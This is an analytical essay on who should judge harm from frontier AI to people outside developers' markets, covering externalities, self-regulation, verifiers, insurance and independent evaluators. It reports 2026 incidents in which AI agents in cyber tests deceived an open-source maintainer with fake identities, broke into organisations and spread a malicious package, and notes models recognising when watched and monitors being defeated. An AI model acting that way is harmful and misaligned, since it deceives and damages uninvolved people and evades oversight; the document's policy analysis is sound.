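# Who should judge the harm that frontier AI does to people outside the developer's market

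## What harm to outsiders is, and what an evaluator is asked to decide

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One model can write software, answer medical questions, look for flaws in a computer network and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build these systems and sell access to them. The companies and their customers get most of the benefit, but some of the possible harm falls on people who never bought or used the system and may not know it exists.

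People disagree about who should judge that harm. The candidates include the developers and the private bodies they fund or hire, independent technical specialists, governments and international bodies, and assemblies of ordinary people. Any of them can act as an evaluator, meaning a person or body that assesses a system's risks and reports on them, whether or not it can stop a deployment.

### Two ways to be outside the market

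An outsider is someone an AI system may harm even though they don't build, buy or use it. Some outsiders are bystanders, such as a patient whose operation is delayed because criminals used an AI model to break into the hospital's computers. The patient may live near the developer, vote for the legislature that regulates it and be able to sue it in a local court. But they can't take their business elsewhere, because they aren't a customer.

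Other outsiders live in a country where the developer neither sells its product nor answers to a regulator. They also have no purchases to withhold, and no official of their own can demand the developer's test results or fine it. This position is common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, could name only a few places with new legal duties for developers, among them the European Union, South Korea and California. The Southeast Asian states' joint guide is voluntary. The review also found too little research on how risks differ between regions, with the greatest need for more in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In many cases, then, researchers know least about the exposure of the people who have the least power over a developer.

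External harm is harm from a deployment that falls on outsiders and is not included in the price customers pay. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe an externality as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect, or that the people who cause it do not fully bear. Their AI examples include higher electricity and water bills near data centres, leaks of private data and the risk of catastrophe. They also say that when a company releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the costs (direct losses, legal burdens, insurance and better defences) fall mainly on victims and institutions rather than on the company or its users.

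Not every loss to an outsider counts as external harm. An evaluator who counted every rival's lost sale would have to object to almost any useful invention. Faivre and Cen, for example, do not treat the replacement of human labour as an externality in itself, though they think its wider effects on public budgets and labour markets may be.

### Why customers' demand does not protect outsiders

A toaster that overheats will most likely burn its buyer or someone in the same household. Buyers therefore want safe toasters, shops want to stock them, and a manufacturer with a bad record loses sales. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American body that certifies consumer products, takes its fees from the manufacturers whose goods it tests. Although this arrangement looks corrupt at first, Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the tests stay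 rigorous because buyers are usually the people whom the products could hurt, and so they value an honest certification mark.

Even when customers are the ones harmed, their demand protects them only if they know about the danger. Smoking, for example, mostly harms smokers, so customers had every reason to care. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that cigarette companies confirmed the danger in their own research and spent decades persuading the public that the science was unsettled.

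Customer demand gives developers little incentive to protect outsiders. In Weil's example, a rogue AI model attacks a company's computers without directly harming its developer or user. Customers get the same service whether or not the attack happens, so they have little reason, apart from conscience, to pay more for a version that is less likely to attack strangers. A developer that spends money on outsiders' safety has to recover it from customers who get nothing for it. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar contrast between tobacco and fossil fuels, whose effects on the climate reach entire populations. A driver who understands global warming still gets the full benefit of the petrol and bears a tiny share of the damage.

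The contrast is one of degree, of course. A toaster can burn down the flat next door, and some customers do care what happens to strangers. There is also a more interesting reply, which is that accidents cost companies money even when the victim is someone else. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works this out in a mathematical model. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, say travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Each firm's profit is its sales minus its production costs, the cost of safety accidents, the fee it pays the provider and whatever it spends on safety. The cost of serving a customer follows the formula

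c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data used in safety training, b is the extra cost that comes from the model's remaining errors, β says how quickly more data reduces those errors, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. Safety spending raises n and lowers c. Since a firm earns more when its own costs fall and when its rivals' costs rise, each firm has a reason to outspend the others. The firms generally end up investing more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

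That qualifies the claim that markets neglect safety, but it helps outsiders less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, accidents in the model cost a firm money through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, so an injury to an outsider enters b only if somebody finds out about it and holds it against the firm. An injury in a country with no regulator and no customers may never enter b. Second, Tsoy finds that the provider, whose position a frontier developer occupies, may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates do not fully repay it for the benefit its safety work brings. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and derives the result from assumptions about ordinary errors, without data on what companies spend.

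### Two cases from 2026

The *Incident Report* of August 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, describes a cybersecurity exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. To see the most that the models could do, staff left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real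 world, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance.

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure on 30 July. OpenAI had just reported that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything comparable. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the test environment.

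A model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get further in. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This matters for Tsoy's model because victims who don't know they were harmed can't complain or sue. Without its own review, Anthropic might have faced no consequences for the breaches.

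Neither case shows how often products on sale hurt outsiders. Both harms came from testing, not deployment. The models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions carry, and Anthropic maintains that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The cases do show that a capable system, working on a task somebody else had set, can reach people who had no part in the arrangement. Awkwardly, the people who exposed outsiders to the risk in the British case were government evaluators, whose job is to protect the public from such risks.

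### A population of one million

A deployment can be good for the market and bad for the population as a whole. For example, an AI system that helps businesses run their computer networks might make everyday services slightly cheaper or better for nearly everyone, but also let criminals ruin a small number of people.

| Group | People | Gain or loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200,000 | +10 | +2,000,000 |
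| Outsiders who gain | 790,000 | +1 | +790,000 |
| Outsiders who lose | 10,000 | −400 | −4,000,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | | −1,210,000 |

An evaluator who counts only the customers sees a gain of 2,000,000 units and approves the deployment, while one who counts all one million people sees a net loss of 1,210,000 and rejects it. Changes in the prices customers pay will not reveal this loss, because the 10,000 people who are harmed are not party to any sale. If the developer had to compensate them, it would owe 4,000,000 units, twice what it could collect by raising prices until the customers' entire gain was gone.

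The losers are also easy to overlook, since 99 people in every 100 come out ahead.

The example is simpler than real cases. It leaves out the developer's own profit and treats the losses as certain. It also assumes that a unit means the same to everyone and that one person's gain can cancel another's loss, which is not true under some theories of impartiality.

### Measuring, setting the threshold, deciding

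When a legislature or a company asks an evaluator whether a system is safe enough, it is asking the evaluator to do three different tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the stages that engineers in older industries go through, which separate these tasks fairly cleanly.

One task is to measure what the system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. In safety engineering, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Tests of a model's abilities supply only part of this. They can show that a model writes working malware, but to assess the risk, someone also has to work out which criminals would use it, against which firms, how much time it would save them and how much more often they would succeed. Similarly, AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its runs but could not say how likely such behaviour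 is under other conditions.

Measuring harm also involves choosing whose harm to look for. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard that, for self-driving cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates alongside drivers and passengers. They add that systematic methods for involving such people are still limited or little used.

In the million-person example, the figures of 10,000 people and 400 units come from measurement, and the result depends on their accuracy. If each loser lost 279 units instead of 400, the total would be exactly zero. Or suppose that either all 10,000 people lose 400 units or none do, and that everyone else's gains arrive either way. Then the expected total is negative only if the probability of the loss exceeds about 70 per cent, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether it does.

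A second task is to set the risk threshold, the level of risk above which the developer must not deploy the system. Older industries have numerical thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

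Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most rely on capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and then requires safeguards. Such thresholds describe what a model could do without specifying how likely the harm is. Some developers also consider only the risk a new model adds beyond what is already available, including rivals' models. Outsiders are exposed to the total risk, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this total can grow under such a moving baseline even though each increase looks small.

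No test result can set a threshold. In the example, one person might accept any deployment whose total is above zero. Another might hold that nobody may lose more than 100 units without agreeing to it, so the system would fail even if ten people lost that much instead of 10,000. The two could agree on every measurement, and skill in testing AI models would not help them resolve their disagreement.

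Then somebody has to decide on deployment. Besides releasing a system fully or not at all, a developer can release it gradually, restrict it to certain users, add safeguards and measure again, or keep it for internal use. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems often run inside the company first, and that little is known about how companies make that decision. The person who decides also has to weigh different risks against one another. Under one principle of risk management, a new risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction in risk has been achieved elsewhere. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the principle does not require that the people who bear the new risk also benefit from the reduction, which could matter a great deal for outsiders.

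Different bodies could do the three jobs. A laboratory could measure the harm, a legislature or an assembly could set the threshold, and a regulator could apply it. Showing that a body is best suited to one job therefore does not show that it should do the others.

### What people want from a judge

People who call an evaluator biased may mean that it lacks independence, disinterest, impartiality or representativeness. An evaluator is independent if it is free from the developer's control, money and favour. It is disinterested if it has nothing personal to gain or lose from the verdict. It is impartial if it gives each affected person's interests their due weight, whether or not it has interests of its own. A group of judges is representative to the degree that it resembles the people affected in the respects that matter.

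Suppose the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive were asked to judge whether the agent's developer may release the model. The maintainer is independent, because the developer neither pays nor chooses them. They are not disinterested, because they have already been a target and are likely to be one again. Whether such a person can still weigh the customers' gains fairly, and so be impartial, is one of the main points in dispute between the candidates. One maintainer, however fair, is also not representative of a population in which most people have never written code.

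An evaluator can also be disinterested without being impartial. A civil servant with a fixed salary and no exposure to the system is disinterested, but may still count only the losses within the country's own borders. No rule about shareholdings would catch this failure of impartiality toward outsiders abroad.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives two reasons why developers' assessments of their own systems tend to fall short. Developers have incentives to be less cautious, and they have limited ability to foresee the risks their systems create for the outside world. An outside auditor whom the developer does not control can remove the conflict of incentives, but may well have the same limited foresight. An auditor in London or San Francisco can be financially independent of the developer and still know no better than the developer how an attack would play out in a hospital in Nairobi.

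## Developers, industry bodies, licensed verifiers and insurers

A developer usually knows more about its own system than any outside auditor. Its engineers trained the model, keep its test logs, and can restrict or withdraw it without anyone's permission. People who want private bodies to judge the harm to outsiders generally start their argument from this advantage, but they disagree about how much of the judging to leave to the developer and who should lose money if the judgment is wrong.

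### The developer as its own judge

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has rejected calls for the industry to coordinate on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta wants no public or private body to govern AI and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly considers safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and he worries that regulation would slow innovation.

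The best argument for this view is that everyone else has to ask the developer for information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside verification but acknowledges that developers hold most of the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. It also accepts that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough. For example, a model may need no outside check when it drafts emails but may need one when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

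Victims can depend on the developer to find out that they were harmed. Anthropic's review in July uncovered break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed, but Anthropic searched only after OpenAI had disclosed breaches of its own. A developer's knowledge helps outsiders only if the developer looks for harm to them and then tells someone, and its customers give it little reason to do either.

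Knowing the system well also doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* reports that he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. He also dislikes the alternative of a single lab in San Francisco keeping the technology to itself and deciding how to hand out the benefits. But The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

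Altman is right that a sensible threshold is rarely zero, since a judge who tolerated no risk would have to ground every aeroplane. But his argument compares total gains with total losses. Suppose that only 700 people in the million-person example, rather than 10,000, lose 400 units each, and that everyone else gains as before. Losses then total 280,000 units and gains about 2,800,000, ten times as much. This may well be a good trade. But the 700 get nothing in return for their losses, most of the gain goes to people who pay the developer, and the developer itself declares the trade acceptable.

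Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll is better evidence that people distrust the judge than that they disagree with the trade-off, since someone could like Altman's ratio and still want another person to check it. It also covered only Americans, so it did not measure the views of outsiders abroad.

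### An industry body without a regulator above it

A developer that holds itself to a strict standard may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the leading companies all follow the same standard, none of them loses customers to the others this way. They can also pool their expertise, which matters because the government's own testers may be short of it. ETV Bharat reports concerns within the industry that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, lacks the skill and money to examine increasingly complex models.

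In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by the brokerage industry, that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that AI developers would fund the new body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Its staff would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks from AI agents.

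At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

For outsiders, compulsory testing is the most valuable part of the plan, because it could stop a dangerous release before anyone gets hurt. But it would cover only developers who want to sell in America, and a model from any other developer could harm a person in Nairobi just as much. Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese companies to submit their models. Not every company chief liked the design. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration.

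OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, seems not to have launched by early December.

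Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. That idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

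As 李 describes the plan, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

Austin's objection is that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it, and that the AI companies' body has no such backstop. ​

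A body set up only by its members has little power over a member that ignores it or leaves. Stan points out that nobody has yet said what enforcement powers this one would have.

The comparison with FINRA has another weakness. Dishonest brokers mostly cheat their own clients, who can complain and move their money elsewhere. Even a faithful copy of FINRA for frontier AI, with a federal agency above it, would have to protect people who are not its members' clients, and its members would gain little commercially from doing that well.

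李 reports a different complaint from rivals, who fear that the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have little say in its standards. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, grants that many people in the leading labs sincerely hold their views about safety, but notes that cheaper models threaten these companies' position. A standard that kept out a cheap and dangerous model would help people outside the developer's market, whatever the motives behind it. They should worry more about a standard that the founding companies already meet.

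### The outside auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports.

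Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text is closer to Zuckerberg's position. Its opening principle is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices, but they did not promise to inspect one another. Zuckerberg signed the accord and called the commitment to audits a significant positive step.

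The auditor assesses only "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company sets the threshold. If a company intends its controls to stop nine in ten attempts to misuse a model against strangers, and they do, the company passes. The auditor need not ask whether strangers should have to accept the one in ten that succeeds.

The company also picks the auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December they agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. An auditor may therefore start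 work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for its controls.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI alignment, has a scheme that takes the threshold away from the developer but keeps the testing in private hands. She calls it regulatory markets. As Weil describes it and the proposals that grew out of it, the scheme works roughly like this:

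1. The government decides what outcomes developers must achieve. In the million-person example, it might say that a deployment's expected losses to outsiders must not exceed 500,000 units.
2. The government licenses independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers against those outcomes.
3. The verifiers compete for business, and each can devise its own tests.
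4. A developer chooses a verifier, pays it and, if the system passes, receives its certificate.
5. The government holds the verifiers to account, presumably by withdrawing the licence of one that certifies dangerous systems.

The arrangement is attractive because each party does what it is good at. A legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear, which is a political question, without knowing how to test a model. Checking whether a model meets that limit takes technical skill that agencies often lack, and the methods go out of date quickly. Supporters expect competition to push verifiers towards better and more current tests. Dean Ball, another advocate of private oversight, compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation.

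Weil objects to the fourth step. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier has a financial reason not to be too strict. This arrangement can weaken verification even if every verifier is honest. Suppose two verifiers estimate the expected losses from the same system at 450,000 and 600,000 units, and the limit is 500,000. The developer will hire the first. If developers keep choosing this way, cautious verifiers will lose clients to optimistic ones.

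Some of the people who want licensed verifiers admit that it is hard for evaluators to be independent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an executive at an auditing firm says that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, and he wants accreditors above the auditors to enforce common rules. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the paper with Kalkar, says in the same piece that it is "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator. These admissions carry some weight because both speakers make their living from this kind of work.

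The fifth step is also difficult when the harm is rare. If a verifier passes a system with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will go by without one. During that time the government would see a verifier with a spotless record and satisfied clients. Outcomes are a good check on verifiers for frequent harms such as fraud, provided that victims report them, but for catastrophes the government would have to examine the verifiers' methods. That requires some of the expertise that the government was not supposed to need under the scheme.

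### What the states have enacted

California and Illinois have each enacted part of such a system. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws as follows.

| Law | Enacted | Whom it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Bodies that want official status as verifiers | They must show a state agency their expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | AI auditors | They must register with the state by 2029 |
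| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Large frontier developers | They must undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |

Weil writes that SB 813 failed, but Kalkar and colleagues list it as law, as does the state's announcement in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The version Weil criticises would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such shield in their summary of the enacted law.

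California now has a way to approve verifiers, but SB 813 doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois requires large developers to undergo an audit but names no authority to approve the auditors, who only have to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Much depends on how Illinois interprets "financially independent". An auditor that earns most of its income from one developer's fees would not be so in any ordinary sense.

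California may go further. In November a group of experts including Hadfield advised the state to set baseline standards itself and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News reports that they also recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, California would come close to Hadfield's full scheme, with a stronger government role at the end.

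Kalkar and colleagues worry about which harms the verifiers will look for. Most American laws and bills that cover frontier developers concentrate on catastrophic risks. Their extreme example is a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of an AI-enabled disaster that could kill 50 or more people or do a billion dollars of damage. Suppose a unit in the million-person example is worth 100 dollars. Each of the 10,000 losers then loses 40,000 dollars, which would ruin many families, for a total of 400 million dollars. Unless people also died, the deployment would fall well below the bill's threshold.

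Their own design has several features that would help outsiders. A verifier would write down its questions, methods and the populations affected before testing began, so that nobody could quietly drop an awkward test. If the developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. The public would get a statement of the result and its limits. The full report would go only to the developer and the licensing body, and also to a regulator or court if the developer had to fix something.

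They would also limit every finding to the setting in which the verifier tested the system, so a certificate for one country or group of users would not automatically cover another. Such a certificate would mislead the hospital in Nairobi less than a general seal of approval, but it wouldn't protect the hospital unless somebody ordered and paid for a test under Kenyan conditions. An American state has little reason to require that test.

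Verifiers may face little liability for their mistakes. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would have protected them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Under that rule, a verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous system could keep its fee without having to compensate the victims for their losses.

### Insurers

Weil would make developers carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger pays for the mistake out of its own capital, and one that overestimates it charges too much and loses business to a competitor. An insurer has a financial stake in its judgment, but that stake gives it a reason to be accurate, whereas a verifier has a reason to please the developer.

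Compulsory insurance matters because a developer can't pay out more than it owns. A small company with assets of 500,000 units risks only those assets, however much damage it does. An insurer with enough capital to cover the full 4,000,000 would charge for the whole risk, so the developer's premium would reflect that risk before it released anything.

Suppose the developer can collect its customers' entire gain of 2,000,000 units by raising prices. For simplicity, this example ignores the developer's other costs and the insurer's profit. If the developer is liable for all 4,000,000 units of harm, it does not deploy. If a legislature caps its liability at 1,500,000, it gains 500,000 by deploying, although the population as a whole still loses 1,210,000. Each person harmed loses 400 units and receives an equal share of the compensation, which is 150.

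The cap can also discourage safety work. Suppose a safeguard costing 300,000 units would cut the number of losers from 10,000 to 4,000, and the 6,000 people it spares would each gain one unit, like other outsiders.

| Liability | Safeguard | Developer pays | Left from 2,000,000 | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 4,000,000 | −2,000,000 | −1,210,000 |
| Full | Yes | 1,900,000 | +100,000 | +896,000 |
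| Capped at 1,500,000 | No | 1,500,000 | +500,000 | −1,210,000 |
| Capped at 1,500,000 | Yes | 1,800,000 | +200,000 | +896,000 |

A developer facing full liability buys the safeguard and deploys, and the population gains. If liability is capped, the developer leaves the safeguard out, because the harm remaining with it, 1,600,000, would still exceed the cap and the developer would owe just as much. In this case, a legislature that capped liability to encourage innovation would get the harmful version of a product that could have been beneficial.

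Full liability has its own fault, because it can block a deployment with a positive expected total. Suppose again that the 10,000 people either all lose 400 units or all lose nothing. An insurer covering the full loss would charge at least 4,000,000 multiplied by the probability of the harm, so the developer profits only if that probability is below 50 per cent. The deployment is worthwhile for the population as a whole up to about 70 per cent, because it also brings small gains to 790,000 outsiders, whom the developer can't charge. Full liability therefore blocks a worthwhile deployment when the probability is between 50 and 70 per cent. With the cap, the premium need never exceed 1,500,000, so the developer deploys even if the harm is certain.

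These results depend on how much of the customers' gain the developer can collect. If it could collect only half, the capped deployment would lose money too.

Insurance also replaces the threshold with a price, so a developer may harm any number of people as long as it can pay for the harm. Compensation afterwards will not satisfy someone who thinks that nobody should lose more than 100 units without agreeing to it, and no payment is adequate for a death.

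### Harms too large to insure, and victims who cannot claim

An insurer's capital limits what it can pay, just as a developer's does. If an insurer with capital of 1,500,000 units faces claims of 4,000,000, it goes bankrupt and the victims receive at most 1,500,000. This has the same effect as a legal cap on liability, although no legislature chose the amount. No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed a large part of the population, and few people might be left to make a claim.

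Insurers also have less reason to judge carefully when disasters are rare. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent each year, an insurer that charges too little will probably collect premiums for decades before one happens. Its managers may have retired by then, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. AI catastrophes have no claims history that would expose the error sooner.

A government could require insurers to hold more capital, or promise to cover the losses they could not. But an official would then have to decide how large a disaster to prepare for, so the government would again be doing much of the judging. The case for relying on insurance is therefore strongest for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. The risks that Altman says he would refuse to accept are mostly outside that range.

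Victims abroad present a simpler problem. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 losers live in countries from which they cannot realistically sue the developer. An insurer's job is to predict claims, so it correctly charges only for those it expects from the other 4,000 people, which are worth 1,600,000 units. The deployment now leaves the developer with 400,000, although the harm is as large as before.

Lawmakers could require insurance policies to pay foreign victims through a simple claims process, without a lawsuit in the developer's country. Victims would still have to know that an AI system had harmed them and show which one. A hospital might trace an attack to a criminal gang but never learn which model the gang used. Even if victims could identify the system, somebody would have to decide who owed them the money. Fathom describes the division of liability among evaluators, developers and the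 businesses that deploy their systems as almost entirely unresolved.

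## Independent technical evaluators

Much of the evidence that victims, insurers and courts would need is on the developers' own servers. A small group of outside specialists tries to obtain it. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo Research and Transluce do related work.

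### What a specialist can find out

Hardly anyone who can use a company's released chatbot can also check the company's claim that its monitoring software catches misbehaving agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the company's internal monitoring, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's engineers presumably knew those monitors far better than a visitor could, so knowing a system well doesn't guarantee finding its faults. This weakens the main argument for letting developers judge themselves.

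The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that outsiders can help in three ways. They can check the developer's tests and reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or lend expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology. A specialist who only lends expertise is working for the developer more than judging it, so the public learns little from a company's statement that it "worked with outside experts". The Forum also maintains that outside assessments complement internal ones rather than replace them.

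Specialists also have a better incentive than the launch team, because an evaluator with no model to sell loses nothing if a launch slips by a month. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". These evaluators still need the developer's permission to see anything unreleased, and their funding and personal ties can also affect their independence.

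Skill and good incentives only go so far, because tests are samples. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent n separate tasks and it never misbehaves. If the agent's true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 test runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. After 1,500, it could still be as high as 0.2 per cent, which would mean 2,000 incidents if customers gave the agent a million tasks.

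The formula also makes the big assumption that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from results about settings that weren't tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognise when somebody is watching them. Mallen still thinks the evidence is fairly strong that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

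### How an assessment runs

An assessment usually begins with a contract. The developer picks an evaluator, and the two agree on a question and on what the evaluator may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies typically draw up a separate contract for each assessment, with terms the public rarely sees. The developer can shape the result a good deal through the choice of question, without altering any data. For example, biologists asked only whether a model helps with biological weapons won't find out whether it can also defraud pensioners.

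According to Charnock and colleagues, most evaluators have had access to a model only through an external interface, where they send prompts and read its answers, and have not seen the company's live internal systems. They may also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but after cutting back its plans it got four.

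We know how little time SecureBio had because it filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluators have adopted. According to NPR, AEF-1 includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but it didn't get SecureBio any more time. If a fifth of the time allowed a fifth as many runs, the rate of misbehaviour that SecureBio couldn't rule out would be five times as high.

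The developer has less direct influence during testing, but it still supplies the model and the computing power and decides whether to answer the evaluator's questions. It may also change the model afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

The developer usually reads the evaluator's draft before publication. It may have good reasons to ask for cuts, since a full description of a working attack would help criminals, and evaluators make factual errors. But a developer that can remove secrets may also be able to remove the evidence for an embarrassing finding. Readers can't tell which it removed unless the evaluator is free to say what is missing and how much it matters.

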